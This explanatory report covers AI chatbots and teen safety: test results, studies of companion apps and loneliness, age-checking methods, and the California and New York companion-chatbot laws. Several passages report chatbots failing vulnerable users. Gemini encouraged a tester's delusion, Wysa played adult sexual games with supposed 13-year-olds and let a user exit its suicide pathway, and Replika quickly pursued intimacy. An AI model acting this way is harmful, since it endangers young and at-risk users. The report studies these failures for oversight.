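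All four chatbots generally responded well to a single, open statement about suicide or self-harm, and better than earlier versions had. But they missed signs of psychosis, mania and eating disorders in long conversations. Gemini, for instance, encouraged a tester who believed she had a device that showed her the future. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered signs, but it treated symptoms of bulimia as a digestive problem for much of one conversation.

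Common Sense Media blames much of this on the length of the conversations. Its side-by-side example for ChatGPT can't establish that, because the short exchange contained an open admission of self-harm and the long one only hinted at it, so either difference could explain the worse reply in the long one. Zuromski and colleagues found some support for both explanations in other research. For example, unsafe content increased as conversations went on in one study, and chatbots responded inappropriately to at least 20% of indirect suicidal prompts in another.

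The November rating for mental health support was "unacceptable". A month earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT as a whole "high" risk, one step lower, so the November rating applies to this use and not to the whole product. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *AI chatbots fail teen mental health tests*, all four companies acknowledged the issue. Some replied that the tests predated important safety updates, and others that their tools were not meant for minors or now had age-based protections.

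The two groups then tested apps built specifically for mental health. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), researchers held more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps between January and April, covering 13 conditions and using accounts for children aged 8 to 15. Brainstorm psychiatrists reviewed every transcript. The researchers also started romantic and relationship scenarios through ordinary conversation, without extended attempts to break the safeguards, which answers one objection to the 2025 work.

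Common Sense Media rated Wysa, which anyone can download, "unacceptable." The app played adult sexual games with supposed 13-year-olds and let a user leave its suicide pathway after a single denial, according to *AI Mental Health Apps*, the web summary of Common Sense Media's report. In Hoodline's *Seattle Parents Sound Alarm as Teen Therapy Bots Go Off the Rails* (2026), Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, called the free app a self-help tool "for adults" and said the version sold to schools had different safety controls. But Wysa's terms allow users aged 13 and over, and the app did not ask new users their age. Two other apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores around the end of testing and were not rated.

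The two apps that schools provide also use AI but did much better, with Sonar rated "minimal" and Alongside "low." On Sonar, trained coaches write to the students and are responsible for every message, while the AI suggests replies and flags concerns. On Alongside, students talk to a chatbot, which alerts school staff when it detects serious risk and closes the chat after 60 messages in three hours. When testers simulated crises, both services had a person on the phone with the child's guardian within 15 minutes, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026).

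Common Sense Media credits the people involved rather than better AI. Alongside's software marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor who trusted that label might not have looked further. A Sonar coach handles about 15 active conversations in a busy hour and sometimes 30 or more, which could tempt a tired coach to approve whatever the AI suggests. A fast response in a crisis also doesn't show that an app improves mental health. A study of Alongside found slightly less distress after one month but no significant reduction after three, and Sonar has no peer-reviewed studies of its effects.

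### Do companions relieve loneliness?

A large enough benefit could justify some of these risks. Companies that make companion apps often cite two studies that report less loneliness among users, but Common Sense Media disputes both.

The first, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, lasted one week. Loneliness fell most on the first day. It followed a similar pattern in the control group, which had no companion, so part of the fall may have come from taking part in a study.

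The second, by researchers at Stanford's School of Education, surveyed students who had used Replika for more than a month. Common Sense Media objects that a month is too short. A bigger problem is that people Replika did not help had probably stopped using it by then, so the survey would have missed them. The data also date from late 2021, when the company had not programmed Replika to start intimate relationships. Testers in 2025 found that it raised the possibility of one almost at once.

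Against these studies, Common Sense Media cites four-week research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and saw less of other people. That comparison has the same problem as the surveys, because lonely people may choose to talk to a chatbot for longer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gives some support to this explanation. It followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is a single study, and it did not look specifically at companion apps.

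Cardinell pointed to Nomi users who say the app saved their lives. Some of them may be right, but his company picked the stories, and they come from adults. No one has proven that companions relieve or cause loneliness in teenagers.

### What a test account can't show

A test account shows what an app will send to a user who behaves as the tester did. How many teenagers receive such messages also depends on how teenagers behave. Suppose testers find that a companion turns sexual in half the cases where a user pushes for it. With the same finding, 1 in 200 teenagers would get sexual messages this way if 1 in 100 pushed, and 1 in 10 would if 20 in 100 pushed.

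The published failure rates have the same limit. Brewster and colleagues' 22% is a share of scripted conversations, so it doesn't measure how often teenagers in crisis get a bad answer. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text, found no study of real conversations between young people and chatbots, or of what happened to the young people afterwards.

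Teenagers' own reports come closer to measuring exposure. In surveys, 34% of companion users reported feeling uncomfortable and one in six young chatbot users reported being shown something unsuitable, but the surveys did not establish what the messages contained. Researchers could find out from the companies' records by drawing a random sample of conversations from minors' accounts and counting the sexual or dangerous replies, including those the user had not asked for. They would still miss teenagers who signed up with an adult's birth date, because the company would have recorded those conversations as an adult's.

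## Can age checks keep minors away from companion features?

In its 2025 work on AI companions, Common Sense Media called for age assurance that goes beyond self-declaration, because any teenager can type a false birth date. Better methods would stop many of those teenagers, but they would also turn away some adults, and a teenager can get around most of them with an adult's phone or ID. California and New York have nevertheless passed laws that will require companies, from January 1, 2027, to either establish users' ages or give everyone a version meant for children.

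### How a company can establish a user's age

In an identity check, the user submits a photograph of a passport or driving licence, and usually a selfie. Software examines the document, reads the birth date and compares the two faces. The company or its contractor learns the user's name and exact birth date, and must then protect them. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to settle a dispute about their age. Identity checks also exclude adults who have no ID, and a 16-year-old may pass by using the licence of a brother who looks like him.

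Face-based age estimation needs only a selfie. A model trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age without trying to identify them. When the US standards agency NIST tested six such programs in 2024, the average error on one set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 a decade earlier. A three-year error can still let a 17-year-old pass as an adult. To keep out more 17-year-olds, a company can admit only users whose estimated age is at least 21 or 25, but this also excludes more 19-year-olds, who then need another way to prove their age.

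A company can estimate users' ages from their behaviour without asking them to provide anything. It runs a model over information it already holds, such as the age of the account, the hours of activity and the topics of conversation. Finding the minors requires profiling every user, including adults who never agreed to an age check. The model has little data on new accounts, and it may misclassify a teacher who asks about algebra homework every evening as a 14-year-old.

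Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system of a phone or computer collects the user's age at account setup, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The operating system and the app store then pass each app an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over), and the law treats the app's developer as knowing that bracket. The developer doesn't need a name or a birth date. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered at setup. The signal improves on self-declaration if a parent set up the device, but is little better than self-declaration if the child did. A chatbot that a teenager opens in a web browser may receive no usable signal.

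Cryptographic proof of age reveals the least personal information. An issuer that already knows the user's birth date, such as a licensing office, puts a digitally signed credential on the user's phone. When a chatbot's operator requests proof that the user is an adult, the phone computes a proof that it holds a valid credential with an early enough birth date. The operator can verify the proof without seeing the birth date or name, and in a well-designed system the issuer doesn't learn where the user presented it. The proof doesn't identify who is holding the phone, so a child who knows a parent's passcode may be able to use the parent's credential.

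### What a 5% error rate would mean

When most users are adults, even a small error rate can block many of them. For example, if a service had 1 million minors and 9 million adults, and its age check misclassified 5% of each group, it would admit 50,000 minors and block 450,000 adults. Nearly a third of the 1.4 million people classed as minors would be adults.

A stricter check admits fewer minors but blocks more adults. Suppose a service has 1 million minors and 9 million adults, and its stricter check lets through only 1% of the minors but fails 15% of the adults. It then admits 10,000 minors and blocks 1.35 million adults, many of whom will have to show ID to get the full service.

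These figures leave out deliberate evasion. If one in ten of the 950,000 minors stopped by the original check borrowed a parent's phone or licence, another 95,000 would get in, almost twice as many as the check admitted by mistake. A company that tests its check only on people who use it honestly will underestimate how many minors get through.

### What Character.AI and OpenAI did

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit teenagers to two hours a day in the meantime. It planned to identify minors with its own model and with tools from outside firms, including the identity-checking company Persona. Teenagers could still use characters to make things such as videos and stories.

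The company's buyer is due to get only adults' chat histories, but it could also receive those of a teenager whom the system mistook for an adult.

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but restricted the content available to them. In January 2026 it began predicting users' ages from signals such as how long an account had existed, when it was used and what age its owner had stated. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get tighter limits on sexual, romantic and violent role-play and on depictions of self-harm. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage restrictions, and an adult restricted by mistake can regain full access by verifying their age with a selfie through Persona.

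Neither announcement included an error rate, so outsiders could not judge from them how many minors each system would miss. A teenager whom either system mistakes for an adult gets the adult product. Mistaking an adult for a minor does less damage at OpenAI than at the other company, because the adult temporarily loses some features but keeps the chatbot.

### From a veto to two new laws

California's first companion law, SB 243, did not require companies to find out which users were minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and its core duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Companies had to refer users who expressed suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If they knew a user was a minor, they also had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours and take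 reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. In his veto message, Newsom supported the aim but warned that restrictions this broad might amount to a total ban for minors, who he said needed to learn to use AI safely. His concern was reasonable given the bill's wording, because a language model can produce almost any text, and few companies could promise that theirs was incapable of a harmful reply.

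Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure. OpenAI had proposed a rival one, and in January 2026 the two merged their proposals into a single measure that would have required age assurance, parental controls and independent audits. The alliance was awkward because OpenAI was defending itself against the Raine family's lawsuit and the OpenAI Foundation would soon help fund Common Sense Media's testing institute. In April, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, criticised the effect the ballot proposals would have had on the Legislature's role and welcomed the subject's return to lawmakers. The coalition still opposed the new bill, SB 1119, unless its author amended it.

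The California Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then analysed the bill in July in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Newsom signed the final version, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026.

New York's S9051B followed on October 28. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, had developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. Common Sense Media later called the bill it had helped write "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026).

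The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require age verification and ban AI companions for minors nationwide. A year later, the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress was still "doing little to regulate AI", and President Trump had warned states against regulating it themselves. Even so, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year.

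### How the California and New York laws differ

The comparison below uses the final text of SB 1119, published by CalMatters (2026), and the text of S9051B, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both laws define a child as anyone under 18.

| | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Almost any conversational generative AI, except some customer service, single-purpose and internal business tools |
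| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent 14 behaviours | Do not provide 12 kinds of feature |
| Relationships | No romantic interest or claim to a special bond | No personal or professional relationship, or role as an authority figure |
| Flattery | None that is excessive for the context | None |
| Memory | Off by default, with looser rules from age 16 | No use of personal or health details after 12 hours or in a later session |
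| Time limits | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | None |
| If the company doesn't check ages | Every user gets the child protections | No user gets the listed features |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | The attorney general |
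| Start | Age checks January 1, 2027; most other duties July 1 | January 1, 2027 |

Both laws can reach general-purpose chatbots. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to cover some of them, since it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker advertises it. New York's definition does not require a chatbot to be capable of friendship. Both laws would probably apply when a student confides in ChatGPT about a quarrel, even if she has never opened a companion app.

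California accepts the operating system's age signal where there is one. For other users, an operator must reasonably determine age under rules that the state attorney general is due to finish by the end of 2026. Eichen and Leong report that the draft rules permit face estimation, government ID and cryptographic proof, and reject self-declaration. Age checks are therefore stricter in a browser than in an app, where the signal may rely on an age that a child typed into the phone.

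New York accepts self-declaration only from users who say they are minors. Until its attorney general issues more detailed rules, an age check must reasonably guard against evasion. Operators must offer more than one method, and at least one must work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

New York's bill lets companies either verify ages or remove the listed features for everyone, though some news reports, including Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, state that companies must verify ages. California offers a similar choice, but an operator that didn't check ages would have to limit adults to two hours a day, so most large companies will probably prefer to check.

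SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors when it takes effect on January 1, but most of the replacements start on July 1. No clause keeps the old rules in force in between. Read literally, the law gives known minors in California fewer specific protections for six months, though the general duty to refer suicidal users to crisis services continues.

The New York bill gives a start date of January 1. Levy and Yanes both reported that date on the day of the signing, as did LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1, 2027, instead. January 1 is the date to rely on unless the governor and legislators agree on a later amendment, which New York practice allows.

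### Privacy and adults' access to speech

Age checks meant to protect children also collect information from adults. Adults who want the restricted features may have to prove their age, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*. New York forbids any other use of the information and requires companies to delete it immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. This reduces the harm a breach could do, provided companies and their contractors comply. SB 1119 has no deletion rule of its own for age data.

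The speech objection is harder to answer. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that New York's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). Supporters can reply that adults need only pass an age check to use the companion features, and can use the rest of the chatbot without one. They can also cite the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. But that case concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors. New York's list includes personal opinions and flattery, which minors are ordinarily free to hear, so the Texas decision helps the state less. Courts would also have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech at all, a question Judge Conway left open in the Garcia case.

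### Flattery, memory and the age line

Brinsa relays two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum that show how hard New York's terms are to apply. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be offering encouragement or forbidden flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts, the law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn her.

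The memory rule could also weaken protection against suicide, because a safeguard may need a user's earlier messages to detect a hint of suicidal intent, as in Sewell Setzer's case. New York bars the use of information about a minor's mental health from any previous session, with no stated exception for safety. California's law avoids both problems because its definition of memory excludes information necessary to keep the child safe. New York could add a similar exception.

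It is also unclear whether a single bad reply would break New York's law, which covers features that produce a listed output "at any point" in an interaction. California requires reasonable measures, so a company that tested its chatbot carefully would have a defence if one reply was harmful. The advantage of New York's rule for parents is that a company can't excuse a harmful message by pointing to its procedures.

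The technology trade group CCIA wants the age line at 13. Its *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) argue that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old does. That's true, but a line at 13 would leave out Setzer, who was 14, Adam Raine, who was 16, and every teenager in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey. California's law gives older teenagers slightly more freedom, with looser memory rules from 16, and lets parents switch off access only for those under 16.

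### Excluding minors or redesigning the product

If companies exclude minors altogether, some isolated teenagers may lose a source of comfort. About one in eight American teenagers had used AI for emotional support in 2025, and chatbots are available at night, when school counsellors aren't. New York's law bars unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response, and California's bars encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but neither forbids a kind answer to a teenager who writes that she is unhappy.

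How much a teenager loses when an age check blocks access depends on the product. In tests by Brewster and colleagues, companion apps referred simulated teenagers in crisis to specific help far less often than general-purpose chatbots did. A teenager in crisis would therefore lose less by being blocked from a typical companion app than from ChatGPT. But the tests did not measure whether a chatbot's everyday company helps lonely teenagers.

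SB 1119 gives small companies a reason to exclude minors. An operator that excludes them must check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and crisis protocol that the law requires of operators that admit them. Audits are not yet a factor for small companies, because the law exempts those with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The maker of a companion app with few teenage customers would save money by excluding them. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot that half the country's teenagers use for schoolwork has more reason to build a version for them.

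Excluding minors works only as well as the age check, because a minor who gets past it receives the full adult product. Redesigning the product for minors has the same weakness if only users identified as minors get the safer version. Companies can reduce the harm by giving the most important safeguards, such as those against encouraging suicide, to users of every age. In the invented example, the 50,000 minors whom the check mistook for adults would then still have those safeguards.
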